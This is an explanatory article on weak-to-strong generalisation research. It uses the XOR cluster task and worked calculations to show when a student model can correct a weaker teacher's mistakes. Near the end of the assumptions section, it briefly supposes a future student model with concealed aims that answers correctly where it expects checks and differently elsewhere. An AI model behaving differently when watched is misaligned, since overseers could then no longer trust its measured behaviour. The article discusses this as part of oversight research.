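# Toy classification tasks in the study of weak-to-strong generalisation: XOR clusters and what they can show

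## Learning from a weaker supervisor, and the XOR cluster task

Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when a machine-learning model trained only on the labels of a less capable model becomes more accurate than that model. It interests researchers because people may increasingly have to supervise AI work that they cannot reliably assess. Developers steer language models largely by having people rate outputs, then training the model to make the highly rated kind more likely. This works when raters can tell good outputs from bad ones, but a rater given a million lines of intricate code may be unable to judge whether it does what the user asked or is safe to run.

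Cases where nobody can check the answers are hard to study directly, because nobody can measure how far the supervision fell short. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI proposed a stand-in that used tasks with known answers. A small language model took the place of the human supervisor, and a much larger one took the place of the supervised system. The large models usually outperformed the small models that supervised them, though they often fell well short of what they could do with correct labels.

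Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect. A future model may have learned a great deal about how people think and judge, so it could copy human mistakes more easily than today's large models copy a small model's mistakes. Large language models were also trained on human text relevant to many of the test tasks, so the abilities those tasks require may be easier to elicit than superhuman abilities would be. Both differences could make the problem look easier in the experiments than it really is.

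### Three training runs and one score

An experiment of this kind needs three training runs:

1. The experimenter trains the *teacher*, the less capable model, on true labels. The teacher then predicts labels for a fresh set of examples. These predictions are the *pseudo-labels*, and some of them are wrong.
2. The experimenter trains the *student*, the more capable model, on the fresh examples with the pseudo-labels and nothing else.
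3. For comparison, the experimenter trains another copy of the student model on true labels. The accuracy of that copy is the *ceiling*.

The same test then scores all three models against true labels. In the situation that motivates the work, the true labels for the last run would not exist. The experiment includes them only to provide a benchmark for the student.

The usual score is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

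PGR = (student accuracy − teacher accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher accuracy)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of test examples right, the ceiling is 90%, and the student gets 75%. The student has gained 15 of the 30 points between teacher and ceiling, so the PGR is 15/30 = 0.5. A student that matches its teacher scores 0, one that reaches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its teacher scores below 0. Because PGR is a ratio, small changes in accuracy affect it greatly when the gap between teacher and ceiling is small. With a teacher at 88% and a ceiling at 90%, one extra point of student accuracy raises the PGR by 0.5, so the score means little without the three accuracies used to calculate it.

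PGR is still in use. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a group of AI research agents had the task of raising it.

### Why a copy might beat the original

Weak-to-strong generalisation is puzzling because the student is trained only to agree with the teacher. Burns and colleagues point out that, with unlimited data, a student fitted to the pseudo-labels should imitate the teacher perfectly, including its mistakes, and so have a PGR of 0.

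A little bookkeeping makes plain what a better result requires. When a task has only two possible labels and the student departs from the teacher on some example, exactly one of them is right. Therefore:

student accuracy − teacher accuracy = P(they differ and the teacher is wrong) − P(they differ and the teacher is right)

On a test of 100 examples, the teacher with 60% accuracy gets 40 wrong. A student that corrects 20 of those errors and spoils 5 of the 60 correct answers reaches 75%. Random copying errors would instead lower the student's accuracy below the teacher's, because the teacher is right more often than not and the errors would spoil more correct answers than they fixed. To outperform the teacher, the student has to disagree with it mainly where it is wrong, even though nothing in the training data marks which labels are mistakes.

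How likely that is depends on the kind of mistake. *Random errors* occur independently of the input. If a teacher mislabels 40% of examples of every kind, the true label is still the more common one for each kind, and a student that learns the more common label will be right. *Systematic errors* follow a rule. If a teacher labels every sarcastic film review as sincere praise, its pseudo-labels fit a false rule perfectly, and a capable student can learn that rule. A weak model's errors depend on the input, which is why Burns and colleagues regard them as much harder to deal with than uniform noise.

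Researchers have offered two broad explanations for the student's advantage. One is that the pseudo-labels bring out knowledge the student already has. A large language model goes through *pretraining*, a long phase of training on general text, before it is trained for a particular task. It may therefore already have most of the abilities the task needs, and even flawed labels are enough to indicate which ones to apply. On this view, the teacher must convey what the task is but need not be good at it. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) formalises this idea by assuming that the strong model has pretrained knowledge of the directions in the data that matter for each task.

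The other explanation is that the student cannot easily fit the teacher's mistakes. The correct labels may follow a pattern that the student learns easily, while the wrong ones follow a pattern that is hard for it to learn, or no pattern at all. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, trace a formal version to Lang and colleagues (2024), who derive weak-to-strong generalisation from the strong model's inability to fit the weak model's errors. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, list three proposed sources of this inability that give the student some advantage over the teacher: a greater capacity to represent patterns, a stronger or different penalty on complicated solutions, and *early stopping*, which means ending training before the student has fitted all of its training labels. They then show, for a simple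 linear model, that a student with none of these advantages can still outperform the teacher if it trains on a moderate number of pseudo-labels, too few to determine the teacher exactly.

The explanations are compatible, and they may be hard to separate in a large language model, because knowledge from pretraining could be what makes the teacher's mistakes hard to fit. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, hold that weak-to-strong generalisation in language models requires pretraining. They accept that several theoretical papers obtain the effect without it, and take those papers to show what is possible in principle. A small network that starts from random weights is useful because it has no earlier knowledge for the labels to bring out. If it beats its teacher, the reason must lie in the data, the network's architecture or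 the training process.

### The XOR cluster task

A task for such networks should be too hard for a simple teacher, within reach of a slightly better student, and simple enough to work out on paper. One old candidate is XOR ("exclusive or"), the logical rule that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

The *XOR cluster task* turns this rule into a classification problem with many inputs. In the version that Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Grok for You*, use, each example is a list of p numbers, x = (x₁, x₂, …, xₚ). The first two carry the signal. Each is −1 or +1 with equal probability, so the pair (x₁, x₂) falls on one of the four corners of a square. The label is their product:

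y = x₁ · x₂

Points whose first two coordinates are (+1, +1) or (−1, −1) have the label +1, and those with (+1, −1) or (−1, +1) have the label −1. Every other coordinate is noise, equal to +ε or −ε at random for some small number ε, and does not affect the label. The data occupy only four points in the first two coordinates, and the noise spreads these into four clusters in the full space.

The noise is small in each coordinate but large in total. In one experiment these researchers set p = 80,000 and ε = 0.05, with 400 training examples. The signal part of each example has length √2, about 1.4, while the noise part is about ten times as long, at 0.05 × √79,998, or about 14. Each training example therefore has a large and practically unique noise pattern, which a model can use to memorise the example's label without learning anything about x₁ and x₂.

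Some papers use a smoother variant. In *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) draw each example from one of four Gaussian (bell-shaped) clouds. The clouds labelled +1 are centred at μ₁ and −μ₁, and those labelled −1 at μ₂ and −μ₂. The geometry is the same because μ₁ and μ₂ are at right angles, like the diagonals of the square.

### Why a straight line fails

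The simplest classifier computes a weighted sum of the inputs and predicts +1 if the result is positive and −1 if it is negative. Its boundary is a straight line when there are two inputs, and the flat equivalent of a line when there are more. Consider the signal coordinates first, with the score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, where w₁, w₂ and b are any fixed numbers. To get the two +1 corners right, the classifier needs

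w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0.

Adding these gives 2b > 0. For the two −1 corners it needs

w₁ − w₂ + b < 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + b < 0,

and adding these gives 2b < 0. No number b satisfies both. Seilkhan and Taizhanov (2026), in *Comparing Classical and Quantum Variational Classifiers on the XOR Problem*, give the equivalent argument for inputs of 0 and 1, and credit the observation to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose 1969 book *Perceptrons* examined the limits of early neural networks.

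Including the noise coordinates still does not let a linear boundary classify all four corners correctly. For any given pattern of noise, their weighted sum adds the same amount to the score at every corner. This only changes b, so the same contradiction follows, and at least one of the four corners is misclassified whatever the weights. A linear boundary can still fit a particular training set perfectly, because 400 examples in 80,000 dimensions can easily be separated by their noise, but it cannot classify new examples reliably.

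### Why four ReLU units succeed

A neural network gets round the problem by combining several weighted sums. Its basic element is the *unit*, which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the sum through a fixed function. A *ReLU unit* (rectified linear unit) outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise, a function written φ(z) = max(0, z). In a *two-layer network*, a first or *hidden* layer of m units reads the input, and an output layer adds up their results with weights of its own:

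f(x) = a₁φ(w₁·x) + a₂φ(w₂·x) + … + aₘφ(wₘ·x)

Here wⱼ is the list of unit j's input weights, wⱼ·x is the weighted sum of its inputs, and aⱼ is the unit's weight in the output. The sign of f(x) is the predicted label.

Four hidden units are enough for XOR. Xu and colleagues write the solution as

f(x) = φ(x₁ + x₂) + φ(−x₁ − x₂) − φ(−x₁ + x₂) − φ(x₁ − x₂),

with zero weight on every noise coordinate. Each unit responds to one corner and outputs 0 at the other three:

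| Corner (x₁, x₂) | φ(x₁ + x₂) | φ(−x₁ − x₂) | φ(−x₁ + x₂) | φ(x₁ − x₂) | f(x) | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2 | +1 |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | +2 | +1 |
| (−1, +1) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| (+1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | −1 |

The output layer then only has to count two of the units towards +1 and the other two towards −1. Three units of this kind cannot achieve a perfect score, so a small difference in size determines whether a network is capable of one.

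That a solution exists does not mean that training will find it. The standard method is *gradient descent*, which starts from random weights and repeatedly changes each one by a small amount in the direction that reduces the *loss*, a number measuring how badly the network's outputs fit the training labels. For a single weight w, one step is

new w = old w − α × (slope of the loss with respect to w),

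where α is the step size. The formula contains the training labels and no other information about the truth. If the labels are pseudo-labels, each step moves the student towards the teacher's answers, right or wrong.

A network can lower its loss on XOR clusters by aligning its weights with the four corners or by fitting the noise in individual examples. Xu and colleagues proved in 2023 that, under suitable conditions, a two-layer ReLU network fits every training label after one step but does no better than chance on new examples, and learns the corners only in later steps. The wrong labels in that study are random flips rather than a teacher's mistakes. The 2025 paper does use a weaker model, a three-unit network, but it transfers that model's *embedding*, the short list of numbers into which its first layer converts an input, to the larger network, which then trains on true labels.

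Neither paper trains a student on a weak teacher's predictions. Oh and colleagues do, using related data. Their examples can contain an *easy signal*, which a linear teacher can use, and a *hard signal*, which only the student can use. As in XOR, opposite directions of the hard signal share a label, so the linear teacher can only guess on examples with no other signal.

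## The case for synthetic tasks, and the assumptions they build in

When a large language model outperforms its teacher, researchers often cannot tell why. Burns and colleagues included SciQ, a set of simple science questions, among their tests, and think it highly likely that their students' pretraining text contained similar questions. A student that beats its teacher on SciQ may have learned not to copy the teacher's mistakes or may have remembered the answers, and researchers cannot tell which from its score. They also have no full list of the patterns a small language model misses, and no formula for predicting which examples it will get wrong.

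Anyone who trains a neural network can record every weight and every update, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, but researchers lack a simple description of the data. They could get round this by training a language model from scratch, changing one thing about its data and training it again. However, *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes the compute required as a severe limit on such experiments, and proposes fitting several of them into a single training run. Smaller models need less compute, but their results are noisy. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports that in models with 1.3 billion weights, a different random start or a reshuffling of the data can move test accuracy by 2–4%. Researchers often hope to detect improvements of about 2% at that size.

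### What the experimenter controls

In experiments on XOR clusters, the researcher writes the rule that generates the data and can set the signal strength, noise level, number of examples and size of each network independently. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) gives this kind of control as its reason for testing a claim about language models on artificial arithmetic problems, arguing that researchers can trace a change in the results to its cause much more cleanly when they fix the task, its difficulty and the sampling in advance.

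In a synthetic task, researchers can even set the teacher's quality directly. In a simulation by Yao and colleagues, the truth is a direction in a 200-dimensional space, and the teacher is another direction 60 degrees away. They keep that angle constant while varying the student's starting point. With language models, switching to a different teacher changes the accuracy and the pattern of mistakes at the same time.

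Burns and colleagues used artificial labels to separate the effect of a teacher's accuracy from the effect of which errors it makes. They took the true labels of their language tasks and flipped just enough to match a weak model's error rate. In one version they flipped labels at random. In others they flipped the labels of the longest or shortest texts, or of those about which a strong model was most or least sure. The labels were equally accurate in every version, yet the students' results varied widely, so a teacher's accuracy is not enough to predict how well its student will do.

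Synthetic data also make it possible to prove what a teacher cannot do. For example, a linear classifier with no constant term has an accuracy of exactly 50% on XOR clusters, whatever its weights. Reversing the sign of every input reverses the sign of the classifier's score but leaves the true label unchanged, because x₁ · x₂ = (−x₁) · (−x₂). For each point and its mirror image, the classifier therefore gets one right and the other wrong, and the two are equally likely. A constant term can raise accuracy to 75% at most, since one corner in four must be wrong. No number of training runs could establish such a limit for a small language model, because the next run might always find better weights.

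### What the researchers wanted to know

The simplified models in this field differ because their designers had different questions. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, wanted a "simple, concrete theoretical setting" in which they could prove that weak-to-strong generalisation succeeds under some conditions and fails under others. They set three requirements: the teacher should do barely better than guessing, the student should still become almost always right, and the student should be able to copy the teacher perfectly. The last requirement makes the setting a better test of the idea, because improvement is unsurprising when the teacher's errors are independent random noise that the student cannot represent.

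Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, asked whether greater size alone could let a student outdo its teacher, without pretraining. They accept that earlier knowledge can help, as when a student who speaks Chinese pronounces Chinese colleagues' names better than a teacher who does not. To rule out that advantage, they used *fixed-feature models*, networks whose first layer keeps its random starting weights while only the output layer learns. Teacher and student draw those weights in the same way and see the same kind of input, but the student has many more units. The teacher trains on unlimited data, so all its error comes from having too few units. The researchers proved that size can be enough, provided the student stops training early. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in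 Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, also let width alone determine a model's strength.

The first layer of these networks never changes, so they cannot show how a student might learn new internal features from flawed labels, which is the process Oh and colleagues wanted to study. They also objected that the more abstract theories do not guarantee that a practical method such as gradient descent will reach the good solution. They chose a linear teacher and a nonlinear student whose first layer does learn, and followed the student's training step by step. Their teacher and student differ in architecture as well as size, so their model cannot show what a difference in size alone would do.

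### Why XOR

XOR is the smallest task that a linear classifier cannot represent, which makes it a simple starting point for a designer who wants a teacher with a provable limitation. With one yes-or-no input, a linear classifier can represent every possible rule. With two, it can represent 14 of the 16 rules, all except XOR and its negation.

Researchers have also used the task to study how networks learn. Brutzkus and Globerson (2018), in *Why do Larger Models Generalize Better?*, used it to examine why networks with more units than they need often do better. In their design, a network needs at least four hidden units to represent XOR. They proved that a network with only four misclassifies at least one corner after training in at least 75% of random starts, because no suitable unit responds to that corner when training begins. A network with more than 32 units very probably gets every corner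 right.

Two papers from 2023 used XOR clusters to study other problems. Xu and colleagues flipped some of the training labels and gave the first proof of benign overfitting (fitting wrong labels while still predicting new examples well) for a neural network classifying data that no straight line separates. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett had earlier found that a network stopped early could classify new points from the same clusters perfectly without fitting the flipped labels. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the stronger signal in the earlier study.

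Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, chose XOR as one of the simplest tasks that show two core difficulties of training. The first is that a network starts near a point where the loss is almost flat, so the first steps have little slope to follow. The second is that a method that keeps the network's features fixed needs a number of examples that grows with the square of the number of input dimensions. Glasgow proved that ordinary training of both layers needs a number roughly proportional to the number of dimensions. With 1,000 dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithms, that means a thousand examples instead of a million.

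Noisy XOR clusters are still in use. Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, treats them as an established benchmark for *grokking*, in which a network fits its training data long before it can predict new examples. In all four papers, however, the training labels are either true or randomly flipped. These papers support using XOR to test how networks learn from data, but they offer little evidence on whether it is a good model of weak supervision.

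### What the tasks assume

Researchers get the control that makes a toy task useful by fixing in advance several things that are uncertain in practice. Burns and colleagues recommend listing such assumptions and testing how far the results depend on them. The table lists seven that are common in this work. "Gain" means the student's accuracy minus the teacher's. The effects in the last column are inferred from how the tasks work, not measured.

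| Assumption | How practice may differ | Likely effect on the gain |
|---|---|---|
| "Weak" means less expressive: the teacher cannot represent the whole rule | A supervisor may understand the rule but be hurried, biased or misinformed | Larger if the errors are scattered slips; smaller if they follow a bias the student can learn |
| Teacher and student see the same distribution of examples | People may label easy cases and then rely on the student for hard ones | Probably smaller on the hard cases |
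| A true label exists and the experimenter knows it | Nobody may be able to check the answer, or experts may disagree about it | Smaller if the toy result relied on true labels to tune training; undefined if there is no right answer |
| The student starts from random weights | A language model starts from its pretraining | Larger if pretraining supplies useful features; smaller if it makes the teacher's mistakes easy to copy |
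| There are only two possible labels | Many tasks have a wide range of possible answers | Could go either way |
| The teacher does not change | A supervisor may learn, use better tools or be misled | Larger if supervision improves; smaller if the student's outputs mislead the supervisor |
| The student has no aims of its own | A future system might pursue aims that it conceals | Smaller, perhaps without any sign of it in the test score |

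The first assumption takes different forms even within the theory. Medvedev and colleagues give the weak teacher a network with fewer units, Wu and Sahai give it inputs in which the relevant direction stands out less, and Yao and colleagues turn it away from the correct direction by a chosen angle. None of these closely resembles a person who runs out of time or shares a common misconception with the other raters. The experiments with flipped labels suggest that such differences could matter a great deal, since equally accurate labels produced very different students.

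Burns and colleagues trained language models on easy chess puzzles with correct solutions, then tested them on much harder ones. The models did about as well as they had without this training, or slightly worse. Since the training solutions contained no teacher errors, the change in difficulty was enough to remove the benefit. However, large models trained on easy examples of language tasks often did well, so the benefit is not always lost.

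Knowledge of the true labels can also affect a result less obviously, through the choice of when to stop training. Medvedev and colleagues' students outperform their teachers only if they stop training at a suitable time, and to measure how the student's error depends on the teacher's, the researchers used the stopping time that gave the lowest error against the true labels. Burns and colleagues tried stopping by the true labels on language models and called it "cheating", because a real supervisor would not have those labels. A gain obtained this way shows what good stopping could achieve, but a developer would need another way to decide when to stop. Burns and colleagues also checked their methods against true labels many times during development, although they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks.

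Restricting a task to two labels makes it harder for a student to outperform its teacher in one way and easier in another. Suppose a teacher is right 40% of the time on every kind of example. With two labels, the wrong label is more common, so a student that learns the more common label will always be wrong. With ten labels and errors spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, each wrong label appears less than 7% of the time, so the correct label is the most common and the student can learn it. But with two labels, a student that disagrees with a wrong teacher must be right, whereas with ten it may choose another wrong label.

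The last assumption is that the student is not deceptive, and no change to the clusters would test it. Burns and colleagues explicitly assume, for their own approach, that pretrained models will be highly intelligent but will not have long-term goals, and so will not be deceptive. A small network trained on XOR clusters has no long-term goals, so it meets this assumption trivially. A future student with hidden aims might give correct answers wherever it expected a check and different ones elsewhere, and its measured accuracy would then be no guide to how it behaves unchecked.

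### Existence proofs, counterexamples and predictions

How much these assumptions matter depends on how a researcher uses the toy task. The least demanding use is an *existence proof*, which shows that something can happen. It needs a correct derivation or a reproducible simulation, and its set-up must be weak-to-strong learning, with a student trained on pseudo-labels alone. The set-up does not need to be realistic, but it should not build in the conclusion. Wu and Sahai guarded against that by requiring that their student be able to copy the teacher.

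Philosophers disagree about how much such proofs show. *Is credibility a guide to possibility?* challenges the step from a believable toy model to a claim about what is possible in the world. One of its stock examples is Thomas Schelling's 1971 checkerboard model, in which counters on a grid stand for residents choosing where to live. XOR cluster experiments are on firmer ground in one respect, because a two-layer network trained by gradient descent is itself a neural network, while a counter only represents a resident. A proof about such a network is therefore already a proof about what some neural networks can do, and further argument is needed only to extend it to language models.

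A *counterexample* is a single case that refutes a general claim. Brutzkus and Globerson's four-unit network refutes the claim that gradient descent will find a solution whenever the network can represent one. Medvedev and colleagues refute the claim that weak-to-strong generalisation always requires pretraining. A counterexample can be artificial, but it has to fall within the scope of the claim, so their result does not settle whether language models need pretraining. If someone claimed that a training method works as a safeguard for any student, one clear failure on XOR clusters would refute that claim.

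A toy task has to meet much stricter conditions to support a *prediction* about real systems. Researchers have to match each quantity in the toy task to something measurable in the real one. Oh and colleagues, for example, suggest that developers could improve a student by selecting training examples that contain both an easy and a hard signal. The experimenter puts both signals into their synthetic data, but with a collection of film reviews, someone would first have to find out which reviews contain both, preferably without using the true labels. The prediction also has to hold under reasonable changes to the assumptions and be specific enough to be proved wrong.

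It may be wise to use synthetic tasks to predict the direction of an effect rather than its size. Wu and Sahai prove that the student goes from guessing to near-perfect accuracy as the number of pseudo-labels grows. They do not expect so sharp a change in practice, because the proof describes the limit of ever larger problems and assumes that the true rule aligns neatly with the structure of the inputs.

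Supporters of idealised models often appeal to physics. Allen-Zhu compares synthetic tasks to frictionless planes, and Simon and colleagues compare solvable cases in the theory of neural networks to the hydrogen atom. The comparison with physics is somewhat too generous to toy tasks, because physicists can use a well-confirmed theory to work out which results for hydrogen carry over to heavier atoms. Deep learning has no such unified theory yet, as Simon and colleagues acknowledge. They expect one to emerge, but they also expect it to break down in many small, handcrafted cases, and XOR clusters are both small and handcrafted. Allen-Zhu excludes tasks that small, shallow models can easily solve, because he considers them poor tests of an architecture, and that standard would rule out XOR. *Position* (2026), an essay on how machine-learning research should proceed, recommends treating theory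 as partial and idealised, and examining trained models directly.

Allen-Zhu has tested whether results from synthetic tasks predict results on real text. He used five synthetic tasks to compare language-model designs, and found that several designs improved when he added a simple component that mixes information between neighbouring words. He then trained models with 1.3 billion weights on real text. Many comparisons were too noisy to be conclusive, but several of the synthetic trends reappeared, including large improvements in two of the weaker designs. Every model failed even the simplest questions that required combining two facts, so these runs could not test what the synthetic tasks had shown about longer chains of reasoning.

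## Calculations on four clusters: which teacher mistakes can be corrected

With only four clusters, we can work out by hand what a student learns from different kinds of teacher mistake. This illustration, which does not come from an experiment, uses 400 training points from the XOR cluster task, 100 from each cluster. The student sorts the points into clusters and gives each cluster the label that most of its points carry. If it trains on true labels, it classifies every new point correctly, so the ceiling is 100%. This student is simpler than a neural network, which has to discover the clusters and can memorise individual points.

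### Three teachers

Teacher A is a linear classifier that predicts +1 whenever 2x₁ + x₂ is positive, so at the four corners its prediction matches the sign of x₁. Teacher B follows the XOR rule but flips 25% of its labels at random, with exactly 25 flips in each cluster for simplicity. Teacher C predicts +1 only when x₁ and x₂ are both positive, so it mislabels the whole cluster at (−1, −1) and nothing else.

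| | Teacher A | Teacher B | Teacher C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels out of 100 at (+1, +1) | 100 | 75 | 100 |
| Correct labels out of 100 at (−1, −1) | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| Correct labels out of 100 at (+1, −1) | 0 | 75 | 100 |
| Correct labels out of 100 at (−1, +1) | 100 | 75 | 100 |
| Teacher accuracy | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Student accuracy on new points | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| PGR | 0 | 1 | 0 |

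Teacher A labels one cluster in each opposite pair correctly, so it scores 50%, like every linear rule through the origin. Noise can spread the mistakes across both clusters in a pair without changing the average score. For example, if noise leads a linear teacher to label 80% of one cluster correctly, the teacher will label 20% of the opposite cluster correctly on average.

Teacher A's labels also contain no information about XOR. Half of them agree with the XOR rule and half with its reverse, so they would fit equally well if every true label were flipped. A student with another source of knowledge might still work out the task, but this student has only the labels. Adding a constant term can raise a linear teacher's accuracy to at most 75%, as in teacher C, which predicts +1 when x₁ + x₂ − 1 is positive.

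Teacher B labels 75 of the 100 points in each cluster correctly. The student therefore learns the right label for all four clusters, and its PGR is (100 − 75)/(100 − 75) = 1. If each label flips independently, the number of wrong labels will vary from cluster to cluster, but a cluster loses its correct majority only when at least 50 of its 100 labels flip. The chance of this in any of the four clusters is less than one in three million.

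Teacher C has the same accuracy as teacher B, but all 100 of its labels at (−1, −1) are wrong. The student learns the wrong label for that cluster and the right one for the other three, so its accuracy is 75% and its PGR is 0. A neural network could also learn teacher C's labels, since the four-unit network that solves XOR reproduces them at every corner if the output weight on φ(−x₁ − x₂) changes from +1 to −1.

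### Where the mistakes fall

This student misclassifies a whole cluster when at least 51 of the cluster's 100 labels are wrong. How the teacher's mistakes are spread over the clusters can therefore matter more than how many there are. A teacher that makes only 51 mistakes, all in one cluster, has an accuracy of 349/400, or 87.25%, but its student gets that whole cluster wrong and falls to 75%. The PGR is (75 − 87.25)/(100 − 87.25), or about −0.96. A teacher that makes 49 mistakes in every cluster is right only 51% of the time, but its student reaches 100%.

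Random mistakes become harmful when the correct majority is small and there is little data. With a flip rate of 45% and 100 points per cluster, there is a 55% chance that at least one cluster will have a tie or a wrong majority. With 1,000 points per cluster, the chance falls to about 0.3%. More data would not help a student of teacher C, because every extra point from (−1, −1) would have the same wrong label.

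### How a network averages out random mistakes

A neural network can memorise randomly flipped labels and still learn the clusters, and the 2023 proof by Xu and colleagues shows how.

After the first step, the network behaves almost like a linear classifier whose weights are a sum over the training points, each multiplied by its label. In a space with tens of thousands of dimensions, different training points are nearly at right angles to each other, so the score of a training point depends almost entirely on its own term in the sum. The network therefore gives each training point the label it had in the training data, even if that label was wrong. It classifies new points about as well as chance, because they have no term in the sum and the contributions of the cluster centres nearly cancel, since opposite centres share a label.

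In the following steps, the correct labels have more influence because there are more of them. Each training point that activates a unit changes the unit's weights along the direction of that point's cluster, and a flipped label reverses the change. If all 100 points from one of teacher B's clusters activate a unit, the 25 flipped labels cancel 25 of the correct ones, leaving the net effect of 50 correct labels. The units that count towards +1 gradually line up with the centres of the +1 clusters and stop responding to the others. The units that count towards −1 line up with the centres of the −1 clusters in the same way, and the network begins to classify new points correctly.

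A student of this kind would agree with teacher B on all 400 training points and correct it only on new ones, so having the student relabel the training points would not help a developer clean up the original labels.

The proof requires the flip rate to be below a small constant that Xu and colleagues do not specify, so it does not establish that a network would recover from teacher B's 25% error rate. In their experiments, they flipped 5% of labels. The proof also covers only a limited number of training steps (the square root of the number of training points), during which no flipped label can gain an outsized influence on the weights.

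With early stopping, a student can also restore the true labels of its training points. *Random Feature Amplification* (Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, 2022) proves that, given a strong enough signal, a network whose training stops at the right time disagrees with every flipped label and agrees with all the others. The paper illustrates this with 5,000 points in two dimensions and 15% of labels flipped at random.

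Their theorem holds even if an adversary chooses which labels to corrupt, provided the total is below a small constant. The four-cluster example suggests why the constant has to be small. An adversary who controlled 51 of the 400 labels (12.75%) could give one cluster a wrong majority, whereas random flips at the same rate would be harmless.

Whether memorised mistakes do any damage also depends on the amount of data and the strength of the signal. Meng, Zou and Cao (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data*, studied a small convolutional network, which applies the same units to each part of an input, on XOR data with a small share of flipped labels. They trained it until it fitted the labels and found that its accuracy on new examples depends on the ratio

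n · s⁴ / (σ⁴ · d),

where n is the number of training examples, s the length of the signal, σ the size of the noise in each coordinate and d the number of dimensions. When the ratio is above a certain constant, the network comes close to the best possible accuracy. When it is below another constant, the error stays a fixed amount above the minimum. Because the signal enters as a fourth power, halving its length means that the network needs 16 times as many examples.

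These results also rely on a clear separation between clusters. *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* (2026) examines XOR data with no gap between the classes. Flipping 5% of the labels at random clearly worsened the test loss and shifted the learned boundary. Without a gap, a few wrong labels can move the boundary past nearby points and misclassify them. A small shift between well-separated clusters misclassifies nothing because no points lie there.

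Teacher B is an idealisation in another way. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) point out in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a weak model is a fixed function of the input, so it always gives the same wrong answer to the same example rather than adding random noise to correct labels.

However, a fixed rule can look random to a particular student. Suppose a teacher gives the correct XOR label except when the noise coordinates x₃ and x₄ are both positive. It will be wrong on about 25% of every cluster, like teacher B. A computer search through all pairs of coordinates could find the rule, but a network trained by gradient descent on 400 examples in 80,000 dimensions would be unlikely to. With enough data, the network might learn the rule and lose its advantage over the teacher.

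### A weak network that misses one corner

A neural network that is slightly too small can make the same kind of mistake as teacher C. Xu and colleagues prove in their 2025 paper on embedding transfer that a network with three ReLU units and no constant terms cannot exceed 75% accuracy on XOR clusters.

A network with three units must get at least one of the four corners wrong, whatever the noise, because each corner needs its own unit. For the network to output a positive score at some point, at least one unit with a positive output weight must be active there. A unit without a constant term cannot be active at both a point and its mirror image, because its weighted sum has opposite signs at the two. The two opposite corners labelled +1 therefore require two different units with positive output weights. By the same argument, the two corners labelled −1 require two different units with negative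 output weights, so the network needs at least four units in total.

The limit holds only when there are no constant terms. If the output can include one, two units are enough, because φ(x₁ + x₂) + φ(−x₁ − x₂) − 1 equals +1 at the two corners labelled +1 and −1 at the other two.

When these researchers trained a three-unit network on true labels, it reached about 75% accuracy, and each unit lined up with a different corner. In the run they show, no unit lined up with (+1, +1). The unit for (−1, −1) is inactive at that corner, and the other two can only push the score towards −1. Small amounts of noise may activate those two units but cannot produce the positive score that the true label requires. A student trained on this network's predictions would be in much the same position as a student of teacher C.

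The researchers instead passed the network's embedding to a larger one that trained on true labels, a method they call GrokTransfer. The embedding consists of the three units' weighted sums before the ReLU function is applied. Ignoring noise, it turns the four corners into these lists of three numbers:

| Corner (x₁, x₂) | Embedding | True label |
|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | (0, 0, −2) | +1 |
| (−1, −1) | (0, 0, +2) | +1 |
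| (−1, +1) | (+2, −2, 0) | −1 |
| (+1, −1) | (−2, +2, 0) | −1 |

All four corners are still distinct, including the one the weak network gets wrong. The weak network's ReLU function turns the −2 at (+1, +1) into 0, but the larger network receives the number before the ReLU is applied. The embedding also replaces 80,000 mostly irrelevant coordinates with three informative ones. Xu and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, the larger network classifies the training points and nearly all new points correctly after one step of gradient descent. In their experiment, a network with 2,048 hidden units trained from scratch fitted its training data by the fifth pass but began to do well on new points only around the 80th.

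A weak model can therefore contain information that does not appear in its predictions. The result does not show that a student can overcome a weak teacher's mistakes, because the larger network never trains on those mistakes. Xu and colleagues leave open whether similar ideas could help with weak-to-strong generalisation.

No published study appears to have trained a student on a weak teacher's labels for XOR clusters proper. The closest is by Oh and colleagues, whose linear teacher has an easy signal to learn from, which gives it an advantage over teacher A.

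### When a simple rule hides XOR

Teacher C's mistakes follow a simple rule, and networks sometimes learn a simple rule at the expense of a more accurate one. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies this in a setting where all the labels are correct. XOR on the first two coordinates always gives the right label. The third coordinate, x₃, is a *shortcut* that matches the label in all but a small fraction λ of examples.

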